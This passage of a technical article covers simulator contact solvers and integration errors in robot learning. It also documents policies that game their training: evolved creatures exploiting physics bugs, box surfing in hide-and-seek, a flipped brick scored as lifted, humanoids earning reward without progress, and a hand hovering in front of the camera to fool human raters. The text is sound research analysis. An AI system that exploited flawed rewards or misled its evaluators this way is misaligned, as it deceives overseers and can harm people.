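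A mass ratio of a million is far outside ordinary robotics, but a ratio of 500 is already difficult, as the example of the crate and the can shows. Beker and colleagues also note that long lever arms and redundant contacts can slow PGS even when all the bodies weigh about the same. For stacks, they describe Erleben's remedy, shock propagation, which solves the layers from the bottom up and temporarily treats the lower bodies as fixed.

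*Newton's method* (unrelated to the engine of that name) uses a system of linear equations that includes every contact's effect on the others. It can find the forces in a few iterations as long as the contacts don't switch between sticking, sliding and separating. MuJoCo uses it by default and usually needs about five iterations, rarely more than 20. Each iteration takes longer than a PGS sweep, and MuJoCo's version works only if the contacts are at least slightly soft.

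*ADMM*, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps two versions of the contact forces. The first solves the linear equations for all contacts but may violate the friction limits, and the second is the nearest set of forces that obeys those limits. The method carries the difference between the two into the next iteration, until they agree. It can reuse the slowest part of the calculation across iterations, and it can handle perfectly hard contacts. Simple and Kamino both use it.

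Le Lidec and colleagues compared the methods on a standing Solo-12, a standing Talos humanoid, and a robot hand with a ball dropped into it. PGS quickly reached moderate accuracy, but in the complex scenes it stopped improving before reaching high accuracy. Newton's method and ADMM reached high accuracy in a few iterations, each requiring more computation. Without a warm start, PGS was fastest, followed by ADMM and then Newton's method, but a warm start made the differences much smaller. Their version of Newton's method was also simpler than the ones in MuJoCo and Drake, so the timings may understate its speed.

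### Forces that cancel out

The opposing forces that stretched the dragged cube arise because a contact-by-contact method adjusts the force at each contact to compensate for the current errors at the others. These adjustments can remain even after the motion is correct. ADMM produced no such forces in the tests, although nobody has proved that it never does. Softening the contacts also removed them, which is one point in favour of MuJoCo's approach.

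The opposing forces can reach the policy through a simulated touch sensor or through a reward that penalises strong contact forces. PGS can also break symmetry because it handles one contact before another. A humanoid standing with its weight evenly on both feet could therefore get different forces under its left and right feet, depending on which contact the solver handles first. According to the MuJoCo documentation, Newton's method preserves symmetry.

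In the walking tests with Solo-12, the contact-by-contact methods were the fastest on flat ground, where their errors did no harm. On slippery, bumpy ground, where PGS sometimes ran out of iterations, computation took longer, especially for RaiSim's method, and much of the speed advantage over ADMM disappeared. Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that situations in which simulations tend to fail can become quite common in demanding tasks such as locomotion. An iteration limit tuned on a flat floor may therefore be too low for the terrain the robot is meant to walk on.

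### How a time step can create energy

Even a perfect contact solver leaves the engine to advance the positions and velocities, and this calculation can add energy. The simplest method, explicit Euler, computes both updates from the values at the start of the step. For a mass on a spring with angular frequency ω, the updates are

x_new = x + v Δt

v_new = v − ω² x Δt

Substituting them into the energy, which is proportional to v² + ω²x², shows that every step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)². A 1-kilogram mass on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre has ω = 100 radians per second. With a step of 1 millisecond, its energy grows by 1% per step and about 21,000-fold in one second. The amplitude of its oscillation grows about 145-fold in that second, although no outside force acts on the mass. With a step ten times shorter, the energy still almost triples every second.

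Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position:

v_new = v − ω² x Δt

x_new = x + v_new Δt

With the same spring and a 1-millisecond step, the energy now fluctuates by about 5% but doesn't grow over time. The method is stable as long as

Δt < 2/ω

which is 20 milliseconds for this spring. At 21 milliseconds, the swing would almost double with every step. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler at all, because the semi-implicit version is better and takes no extra work.

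The stiffest and lightest part of a scene determines the limit on the step size. A 10-gram fingertip on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre has ω = 1,000 radians per second, so the step must be shorter than 2 milliseconds. If an engine modelled contacts as ordinary springs, a 10-gram can that should sink no more than 0.1 millimetres under 10 newtons would need a step below 0.63 milliseconds. MuJoCo avoids this by adjusting the contact stiffness to the mass, so that the time constant alone determines how fast the contact responds.

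Fully implicit Euler calculates the spring force from the position at the end of the step. It is stable for any spring and any step size, but it has the opposite error: it loses energy, dividing it by 1 + (ωΔt)² in each step. The spring whose energy grew 21,000-fold in a second would instead have its energy cut by the same factor. A simulated robot with springs in its legs would therefore seem to need more motor power to hop than the real one does.

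Spinning bodies can gain energy too, even without a spring. The MuJoCo documentation reports that an example model of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges with the engine's Euler method. The recommended method, implicitfast, handles this model well but diverges on a complicated pendulum. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, conserves the pendulum's energy well. It is less suitable for robots with strong damping, and its advantage shrinks during contact because forces that start and stop abruptly reduce the accuracy of higher-order methods. Virtual creatures evolved in simulation have gained energy from integration errors.

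In September 2026, MuJoCo added an integrator called discrete, which solves the contacts and the implicit update together. It keeps stiff springs and position-controlled joints stable at steps far beyond the 2/ω limit, but it overdamps the motion, and more so at larger steps. According to the documentation, the method is still under development.

### Debugging a slipping can

Suppose a developer uses MuJoCo to train a policy to hold a drinks can for ten seconds. The physics step is 2 milliseconds, and the contact settings are the defaults except for the round friction cone. In every trial, the can slides 2.5 centimetres down between the fingers.

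The developer doubles the friction coefficient in case it was too low, but the can slides just as fast. Squeezing harder doesn't help either. The two likely causes left are a solver that stops before converging and soft friction.

In *How to eliminate slippage when grasping soft objects with Flex backend?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, Bradley described a similar problem in Flex, an older NVIDIA engine, where a soft object slipped out of a gripper. According to the answer, the main cause was probably that the solver had not converged, because of too few iterations, too many contacts or badly matched masses. Bradley had already raised one of the iteration settings with little effect, but one unsuccessful change of this kind doesn't rule out the solver as the cause.

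In the MuJoCo example, the developer can raise the iteration limit and tighten the error tolerance until the computed forces stop changing. If the can still slides at 2.5 millimetres per second, the softness is to blame. The slip formula then predicts what each remedy achieves:

| Change | Slip per second | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 mm | |
| Time constant of 4 ms | 0.5 mm | Impact forces about five times as high |
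| Time constant of 2 ms and step of 1 ms | 0.25 mm | Twice as many steps, and even harder impacts |
| impratio of 10 | 0.25 mm | The equations become harder to solve |
| noslip pass | Almost none | More computation, and occasional instability |

The developer would probably try impratio first, since it leaves the impacts and the number of steps unchanged. But the solver may need more iterations, and a limit of three iterations per step, as in MuJoCo Playground's humanoid model, could bring the slip back. Halving the step would roughly double the physics time in each of the thousands of parallel copies.

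The acceptable amount of slip depends on the task. With the original settings, the can slides 5 millimetres if the robot lifts it into a basket within two seconds, which a good grip can tolerate. Over a minute it would slide 15 centimetres, more than its own height, and a policy might learn to keep adjusting its grip on an object that would stay still in a real hand.

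## How training finds and uses errors in the physics

Some simulator errors lower a policy's reward, and the policy can learn to compensate for them, for example by repeatedly adjusting its grip on a can that slowly slips. Other errors raise the reward, and training makes the behaviour that triggers them more common.

### Why selection favours errors

Let J_real(π) be the return that a policy π would earn if the physics were correct. The simulator reports

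J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for the policy with the largest sum, so a policy can win through a high true return, a large favourable error, or some of each.

Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, and an error in the physics engine gives 1 extra unit of reward per step in one of them. In a trial of 1,000 steps, a random policy that visits all states equally often collects an average of 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 extra units, too little to notice. A trained policy can go to the faulty state and stay there, collecting up to 1,000 extra units. If the intended behaviour earns half a unit per step, or 500 per trial, exploiting the error earns more even if the policy needs 400 steps to reach the faulty state, since the remaining 600 steps give 600 units. An error that gives the extra unit only once per trial would hardly affect what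 the policy learns.

Errors can have this effect even if they aren't favourable on average. Suppose two policies would both earn 100 in reality, and the simulator adds or subtracts 10 at random for each. The higher of the two simulated scores is 105 on average, because at least one policy gains 10 in three cases out of four. With ten policies, the highest score averages almost 110.

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) consider policies trained in n simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction values or delays. They prove that the best average score over those n simulators is, in expectation, at least as high as the best average any policy could achieve over all the simulators that might have been drawn. They call the difference the simulation optimisation bias. It tends to shrink as n grows, because a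 quirk of one simulator then has less effect on the average. However, the proof assumes that the simulators are right on average, and drawing more of them doesn't help if they all share the same collision bug.

Training also has to reach the faulty state before it can exploit the error. In the 153 million steps that Al-Hafez and colleagues used for their humanoid, a random policy could visit each of 10,000 states about 15,000 times. If random motion reaches a state once in a billion steps, only about one run in seven of that length would find it. Errors are easier to find when the reward for exploiting them increases gradually. The energy that explicit Euler adds to a vibrating part grows with the frequency, so vibrating slightly faster already brings slightly more reward. An error that requires one exact collision has no such gradual increase to guide training.

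Policies learn to avoid physics errors that reduce their reward. If an engine ejected every can that the gripper released near the basket wall, a policy would learn to release cans in the middle. A developer who watches only trained policies will therefore mostly see errors that increase reward.

### Evolved creatures, a brake and a video game

Many documented cases come from digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Digital evolution needs no gradient, but it selects for high scores, so the same argument applies.

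In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims bred simulated animals made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled the torques at their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that when Sims selected for swimming, creatures evolved that moved quickly through the water by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used a simple Euler method, whose integration errors added up during fast motion and created the energy that propelled them.

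When Sims selected for jumping, the fault was in the collision code. If two parts of a creature collided corner to corner in a certain way, the engine threw the whole creature into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Sims wrote that evolving creatures will "inevitably" discover and exploit any bug in the simulation. This is too strong as a general rule, because creatures won't evolve to exploit a bug that none of them triggers or that lowers their score.

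Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator used long time steps for robots with few cells and short ones for robots with many, which were assumed to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps for them. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out again with a force that took no energy from the robots. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

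A long time step can let a robot gain energy from contact, as a bouncing ball shows. The ball weighs 100 grams, and the ground acts like an undamped spring of 10,000 newtons per metre. The engine uses semi-implicit Euler with a step of 4 milliseconds, which is within the stability limit. Depending on the timing, the ball may be barely inside the ground or a whole step's travel deep when the engine first detects the overlap. If gravity is ignored during the contact, this depth alone determines the ball's energy after the bounce, which ranges from 0.65 to 1.54 times the original. A ball that lands at random moments gains about 6% per bounce on average, while a robot that timed a landing perfectly would gain 54%. With a step of 1 millisecond, even perfect timing gains less than 3%.

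Cheney's group increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed the rule for the time step.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a brake that stops aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and the pilot, and a force of zero counted as no stress.

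NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. Once the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

### Hide-and-seek

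*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents were spheres that moved by applying a horizontal force and a turning torque to themselves. They could also grab the nearest object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

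A game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed outside an 18-metre square received −10. The reward did not depend on boxes or ramps in any way, but the agents learned to use both:

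| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the forts and jump in |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort |

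The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others are approximate totals from Baker and colleagues.

To surf, a seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, moved onto the box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' fort. A person could not do this, because someone who stands on a crate and pulls it forward also pushes it backward with their feet, and the two forces cancel. The simulation applied the movement force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent was touching the ground, and applied no equal and opposite force to any other body. Grabbing tied the box to the agent, so the force moved both.

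The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The loophole existed from the first game, but it was of little use while the seekers could move a ramp. Even after the hiders started locking the ramps away, the seekers took another 270 million games, or about 65 billion time steps, to discover surfing. Anyone who had stopped training after 200 million games would have seen forts and ramp use but not surfing.

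Smaller training runs would also not have produced surfing. OpenAI's post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, reports that runs with an eighth or a quarter of the standard batch size (the amount of experience behind each update) did not even reach the fourth stage in the time allotted. Agents trained without the random walls and rooms went through two to four stages and never surfed.

Better-tuned training can have a similar effect to longer training. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a researcher's essay on Interconnects, describes an agent that controlled the half-cheetah, a standard simulated runner. With carefully tuned training settings, the agent found a solution so odd that it is now on DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. The essay treats simulator exploitation as a form of over-optimisation.

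The hide-and-seek agents found other loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of anecdotes, describes early versions of the environment that had no boundary. Hiders would pick up a wall and run away behind it indefinitely, so the researchers enclosed the play area and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, so that the seekers could no longer use it. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

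### Bugs and design choices

In box surfing, MuJoCo correctly computed the motion that follows from the force it received, although Dharna and colleagues call the behavior a bug in the physics simulator. The environment's designers had chosen that force as a simple substitute for legs, which is a reasonable approximation as long as the agents stay on the floor. Baker and colleagues list surfing as an inaccuracy in the design of the environment and mention inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately.

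Sorted by the four kinds of error, the cases look like this:

| Behaviour | Fault | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching to swim | Integration creates energy in fast motion | Approximation |
| Jumping by self-collision | The collision code mishandles some corner contacts | Bug |
| Vibrating across the ground | Small robots get a long time step | Approximation |
| Braking with enormous force | The force overflows to zero | Bug |
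| Walking up walls | Fault in the Torque engine | Bug |
| Box surfing | The movement force also works off the ground | Approximation |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Probably soft contact | Approximation |
| Running away forever | No boundary and no penalty | Task error |

The entry for the ramps is a guess based on how MuJoCo works. A hard enough push against a soft contact may drive the ramp so deep into the wall that the solver pushes it out on the far side. Sims's creatures that grew tall and fell over to score as fast movers would be another example of a task error, since falling over is physically realistic.

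One of the newer cases may not involve a simulator error. Batra and colleagues were looking for as many different humanoid gaits as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Such tasks usually end a trial when the torso drops too low, but the researchers deliberately removed that rule to see what would happen. The humanoid fell over and propelled itself forward with its hips, with both feet in the air almost the whole time. A person can also shuffle along without using their feet, and the usual rule would have ended the trial, but Dharna and colleagues group this case with exploits of bugs in the physics engine.

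These errors need different fixes. An update to the Torque engine could have stopped NERO's robots from climbing walls. To stop the surfing, which no MuJoCo update would have prevented, the environment's builders would have had to switch off the movement force whenever an agent left the ground.

### Recent cases from robotics

Recent papers about physical robots describe less spectacular behaviour. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on training robot hands, reports that policies "frequently" exploit physics that exists only in the simulator, typically unrealistic friction, and then fail on the real hand. If the cause is a friction value that is too high, this is a description error. It is hard to see because a simulated hand that holds an object with too little force still appears to have a good grasp.

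*Real-IKEA* (2026) describes a similar "friction trap" in policies that open furniture. It argues that a policy trained with accurate contact shapes and realistic drawer resistance escapes the trap and learns to use the handle's shape. On this view, better physics fixes the exploit without an extra penalty.

*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) compared the same kind of controller in two simulators, using a four-legged robot with an arm. Isaac Gym introduced oscillations, while MuJoCo gave smoother motion but let the feet drift at its default friction. The oscillations and drift are contact artifacts, and they would be exploits only if they had raised the reward during training. The controllers worked on the real robot except in extreme poses, so they probably didn't depend much on either artifact.

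### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts. Only some of the stories involve physics. Both collections are evidence that exploits occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because neither counts the training runs in which nothing strange happened.

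The selection could distort the picture in either direction. Researchers are more likely to submit a funny story than a dull one, which makes exploits look more common and more spectacular than they are. But many researchers fix the bug, start again and never publish anything about it. Minor faults, such as a hand with a slightly weak grip, would probably go unreported even if someone noticed them.

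Retellings can also change the details. According to Packt Hub's summary, hiders ran away endlessly "in rare cases", but Dharna and colleagues write that hiders in the early versions would always win this way.

Dharna and colleagues compare the humanoid on its hips with an earlier study's six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back to move without using its feet. They take such parallels as evidence that creativity and even mischief are the rule for AI agents. The parallel shows that quite different algorithms can find the same loophole, but not how many training runs end this way.

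Seeing what happens after a bug is fixed gives stronger evidence than the anecdotes alone. NERO's robots stopped climbing when the developers fixed the bug, so it is fairly clear that the bug caused the climbing.

To estimate how often policies exploit physics errors, researchers would have to check all their trained policies for them, and few seem to do so. Among 21 methods for turning an object in a robot hand, Abuelsamen found none with a reward that penalised overlap between the hand and the object. None of the papers in the survey reported how far a fingertip sinks into an object during a grasp. A policy could therefore get a better grip by sinking its fingers into the object, and readers could not tell from the published results. The overlap isn't difficult to measure, since NVIDIA's assembly tasks already compute it and reduce the reward as it approaches a millimetre.

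Counting failures on real robots would not show how often policies exploit friction, because failures have many causes. Abuelsamen found that when researchers identified why a robot-hand policy failed on hardware, the cause was usually perception or the motors, not contact. The claim that policies "frequently" exploit friction may be right, but testing it requires counting the policies that did and those that did not.

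A small sample of trained policies wouldn't show how common exploits are. If a laboratory inspected 20 policies and found no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Exploits as a way to find bugs

Lehman and colleagues call the physics exploits "unintended debugging" and consider them useful because they expose faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator. In Feldt's brake example, nobody had been looking for the overflow. Finding it led Feldt to propose evolution as a method for testing software, an early contribution to what became its own field. Training also covers far more situations than a human tester could.

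But training is a one-sided test of a simulator, because it exposes errors that increase reward and hides those that reduce it. Programs such as PhyFu, which Zhou and colleagues mention, deliberately search physics engines for violations of physical laws, so they can report an error whether or not it increases reward.

Someone also has to notice that the result is wrong. Feldt became suspicious because the solutions were too good and came too soon. There are no such warning signs in the simulator when a policy relies on too much friction, and the developers may learn of the error only when the real robot drops something.

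Repairs can take several rounds. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

For a team that trains robots, each round of finding and fixing an error this way requires another training run. Box surfing appeared only after 380 million games. A programmer who suspected a flaw in the movement force could have found the same loophole in a single trial by lifting one agent off the floor and applying the force.

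## Rewards and success checks: when the task is stated wrongly

Training selects for high scores, whether an error in the physics or the reward makes them possible. Asking whether the behaviour would still score well if the physics were exact usually distinguishes the two. Exact physics here means that bodies move as they would in reality, which is a stricter condition than an engine solving its own equations correctly. If the behaviour would no longer score well, the fault lies in the simulator. If it would, the reward or the success check is wrong, and a better engine will not help. Box surfing is a physics error by this test, because nobody can drag along the crate they are standing on.

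### Falling, somersaulting and flipping

To evolve virtual creatures that move over land, Sims first scored each one by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and that some added a somersault to keep moving. A stiff tower 10 metres tall shifts its centre 5 metres sideways as it topples, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, and a taller tower scores higher. Real towers fall too, so the error is in the task and not the physics. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to fall and settle before measuring its movement.

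Peter Krčah later evolved creatures to jump, scoring them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but evolution occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved. A 1-metre tower has its centre of gravity at about 50 centimetres, far higher than the small jumpers reached.

Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high, again without jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. Exact physics would allow this as well. Lehman and colleagues describe no further fix, but Krčah could have used the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment. That score would stay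 low for a tower, which always has a block on the ground, and for a somersaulting creature, which nearly always has one close to it.

The flipped Lego brick comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. A simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers also rewarded partial progress at every time step:

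| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The fingertips would close near the brick | 0.125 |
| The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The brick is stacked | 1 |

The assumption in the second row is that only a gripper can lift a brick that high. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues at one point measured the height at the wrong place on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm can raise that face by the height of the brick by turning the brick over, without having to hold it. A real brick would behave the same way. Popov and colleagues don't describe the repair, but the diagnosis implies measuring the height somewhere else. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick.

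In another failed version, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the last part of the movement takes ten steps without any reward. The arm then loses 2.5 points compared with holding the brick. A stacked brick earns 0.75 more per step than a held one, so the arm makes up the loss after four steps. Stacking is still the best behaviour under this reward, but until the policy completes a stack, attempting one only lowers its total reward.

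A known remedy is to reward changes in progress instead of progress itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give the formula for the extra reward, which dates from 1999:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any measure of progress, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. Adding a reward of this form provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is 0.25 for a lifted brick and γ is close to 1, lifting the brick earns about 0.25 once, dropping it loses 0.25, and holding it earns almost nothing. Flipping the brick would still earn 0.25, but only once instead of at every step.

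Popov and colleagues also trained policies without partial rewards. They started trials at random points along successful attempts, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper. A reward of 1 for a finished stack was then enough, and the policies learned the task within a million steps. The method needs a person or policy that can already stack.

### How a walking reward is put together

A walking policy has two essential objectives, according to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026): follow the commanded velocity, and avoid whatever ends the trial, usually a fall. Most of the other terms are penalties. A simplified version looks like this:

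r = exp(−(v_target − v)²/σ²) − w₁ Σ τ² − w₂ Σ (a − a_previous)² − w₃ Σ v_slip²

- The first term is 1 at the target speed and falls towards 0 as the speed error grows. The width σ determines how quickly.
- The second penalises the motor torques τ, which keeps the robot from wasting energy.
- The third penalises differences between successive actions a, which make the motion jerky.
- The last penalises the horizontal speed of any foot that is on the ground. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), it counts only if the contact force has recently exceeded 1 newton, so a policy could drag a foot very lightly for free.

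The reward function needs no separate term for falls, because a fall ends the trial and the robot loses the reward it would have collected afterwards.

Whether this works depends on the weights. The example here is a four-legged robot with 12 motors, a target speed of 1 metre per second and σ = 0.5, ignoring everything except speed and torque. The torque figures are invented but plausible. The smallest weight, 0.0001, comes from *FT-WBC* (2026), which uses it for a legged robot with an arm.

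| Behaviour | Speed reward | Sum of squared torques | Total at w₁ = 0.0001 | Total at w₁ = 0.0004 | Total at w₁ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 2,700 | **0.73** | −0.08 | −1.70 |
| Shuffling at 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 800 | 0.29 | **0.05** | −0.43 |
| Standing still | 0.02 | 300 | −0.01 | −0.10 | **−0.28** |

Walking scores best at the smallest weight, shuffling at four times that weight, and standing still at ten times. In the last column, every total is negative, so falling over immediately beats all three. Standing for 1,000 steps loses 280 points, so falling would still score higher even with a one-time penalty of 100 points. A perfect physics engine would give the same ranking.

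One way to deal with heavy penalties, described in *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025), is to set the reward to zero whenever it would be negative. In the example, the robot then gains nothing by falling. But the reward in the middle column still favours shuffling, and in the last column all three behaviours earn zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

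*GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to place their feet on given points, starts its penalties at zero and raises them with the difficulty level. The level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages of a trial and drops when it completes fewer than five. If the penalties became so heavy that the robot stopped moving, the level would drop, which would reduce the penalties.

The reward in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a term meant to keep the robot from standing still. Without it, the robot could stay in place and receive the full rewards for steady feet, no slipping and smooth motion.

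Leaving out a penalty can also change what a robot learns. When researchers on the footstep-planner project removed the penalty for stair edges, the two-legged robot Cassie stepped close to the edges and often slipped. When they removed the penalty for bumping into steps, Cassie learned to feel for each step with its toe before climbing it.

### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not the best possible. Eureka automated this process with GPT-4, which received the environment's source code and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate rewards as short programs. Each candidate was used to train a policy in Isaac Gym, and the reward whose policy scored highest on the task's own measure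 was selected. GPT-4 was then given a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. A run had five such rounds.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The comparison used the same score that had selected Eureka's rewards, so a loophole in that score would have favoured Eureka.

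Rewards chosen only in simulation can also fail on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a policy trained with a Eureka reward did not walk on the real Go1, a four-legged robot. The follow-up project, DrEureka, also instructed the language model to keep the behaviour safe. With the same unvaried simulator physics, the policy trained with its reward walked at 1.21 metres per second on the real robot. With randomised physics, the best policy reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a human-written reward. By the test above, the first policy's failure was at least partly a physics problem, since its behaviour scored well only in the simulator. Changing the reward still helped, probably because the new reward steered the policy away from motions that the simulator gets wrong.

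Wang and colleagues studied why generated rewards fail, mostly in MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. The puzzles have no contact physics, so the failures there are task errors. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and solved only about 5% of its trials. Other rewards used the wrong numbers for actions, a mistake that disappeared once the prompt described the interface completely.

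Their repair starts with a short training run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of trials, the language model receives a warning and rewrites the reward. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, this raised the success rate from 58% for a single attempt to 98%. But giving the model a fixed list of common mistakes, instead of a warning about the particular run, raised it to 88%. When the single attempt had the same list and the full interface description, none of six comparisons across three language models showed a statistically reliable benefit from the rewriting. The repair also didn't reliably help with simulated running and hopping, where there is no clear moment of success to compare the reward with.

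Better search doesn't fix a badly specified target. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards, and adds two of its own. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and judged all nine of these unnatural.

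The researchers then wrote two motions by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training. A humanoid can earn a reward for its speed at each moment without making overall progress. If the target speed is 1 metre per second, it can sway forward at that speed for five sixths of the time, snap back at 5 metres per second for the rest, and end where it began.

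In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The exact force depends on how the simulator models contact, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of force for scratching an itch.

Some recent methods rely less on the language model to specify the reward. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports that generated rewards are brittle and often don't follow the instruction, particularly for unusual bodies such as four-legged robots with wheels. Its language model instead writes code for a rough example motion, which a policy learns to imitate with real physics. Policies trained this way worked on physical robots. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), the model proposes rules about the gait, and the numbers in those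 rules come from recordings of expert motion. The method discards any rule that the experts repeatedly break. The researchers have tested it only in simulation.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the human-written reward except at steps where it is too high. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method uses their feedback to lower the reward at those steps. For the Lego arm, it could reduce the reward for flipping without changing the one for reaching.

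### Judging from a video

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers. In *RDA* (2026), a model instead uses images of the trained policy to identify which part of the task went wrong. This can reveal a flipped brick that the reward counts as a grasp, but only if the images show the relevant detail. In the reward-design comparison, human ratings of whether a task was complete agreed well with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation was much lower for assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26), where success depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force or exact speed. A model that judged videos also scored clips in which the outcome wasn't visible.

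In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to exploit this kind of blind spot. Paul Christiano and colleagues were training it to grasp an object without a manually written reward. People compared pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. As Dharna and colleagues explain, the people saw the scene from only one direction. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. Exact physics would not have made this view less misleading. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

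### What success checks miss

A success check is usually a short script that inspects the final state, such as whether the can is inside the basket. It ignores how the can got there, so an ejected can that falls back in still passes. (Checks can also fail a correct placement.)

Some checks are even looser. Meta-World, a set of tasks for robot arms, records at each step whether its success condition holds, and the reward-design comparison counts a trial as successful if the condition holds in at least one step. A trial can therefore pass even if the object reaches its target and then rolls away. HumanoidBench counts a total reward of 700 as success, so any behavior that earns reward without doing the task also counts toward success.

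Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often successful trials break a safety rule. They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Eighteen policies performed LIBERO's tabletop tasks, with 800 trials each, and nine performed kitchen tasks from a collection called RoboCasa-365, with 900 trials each. The researchers left the tasks and success checks unchanged and applied eight rules to the recorded trials:

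| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Highest force at any monitored contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
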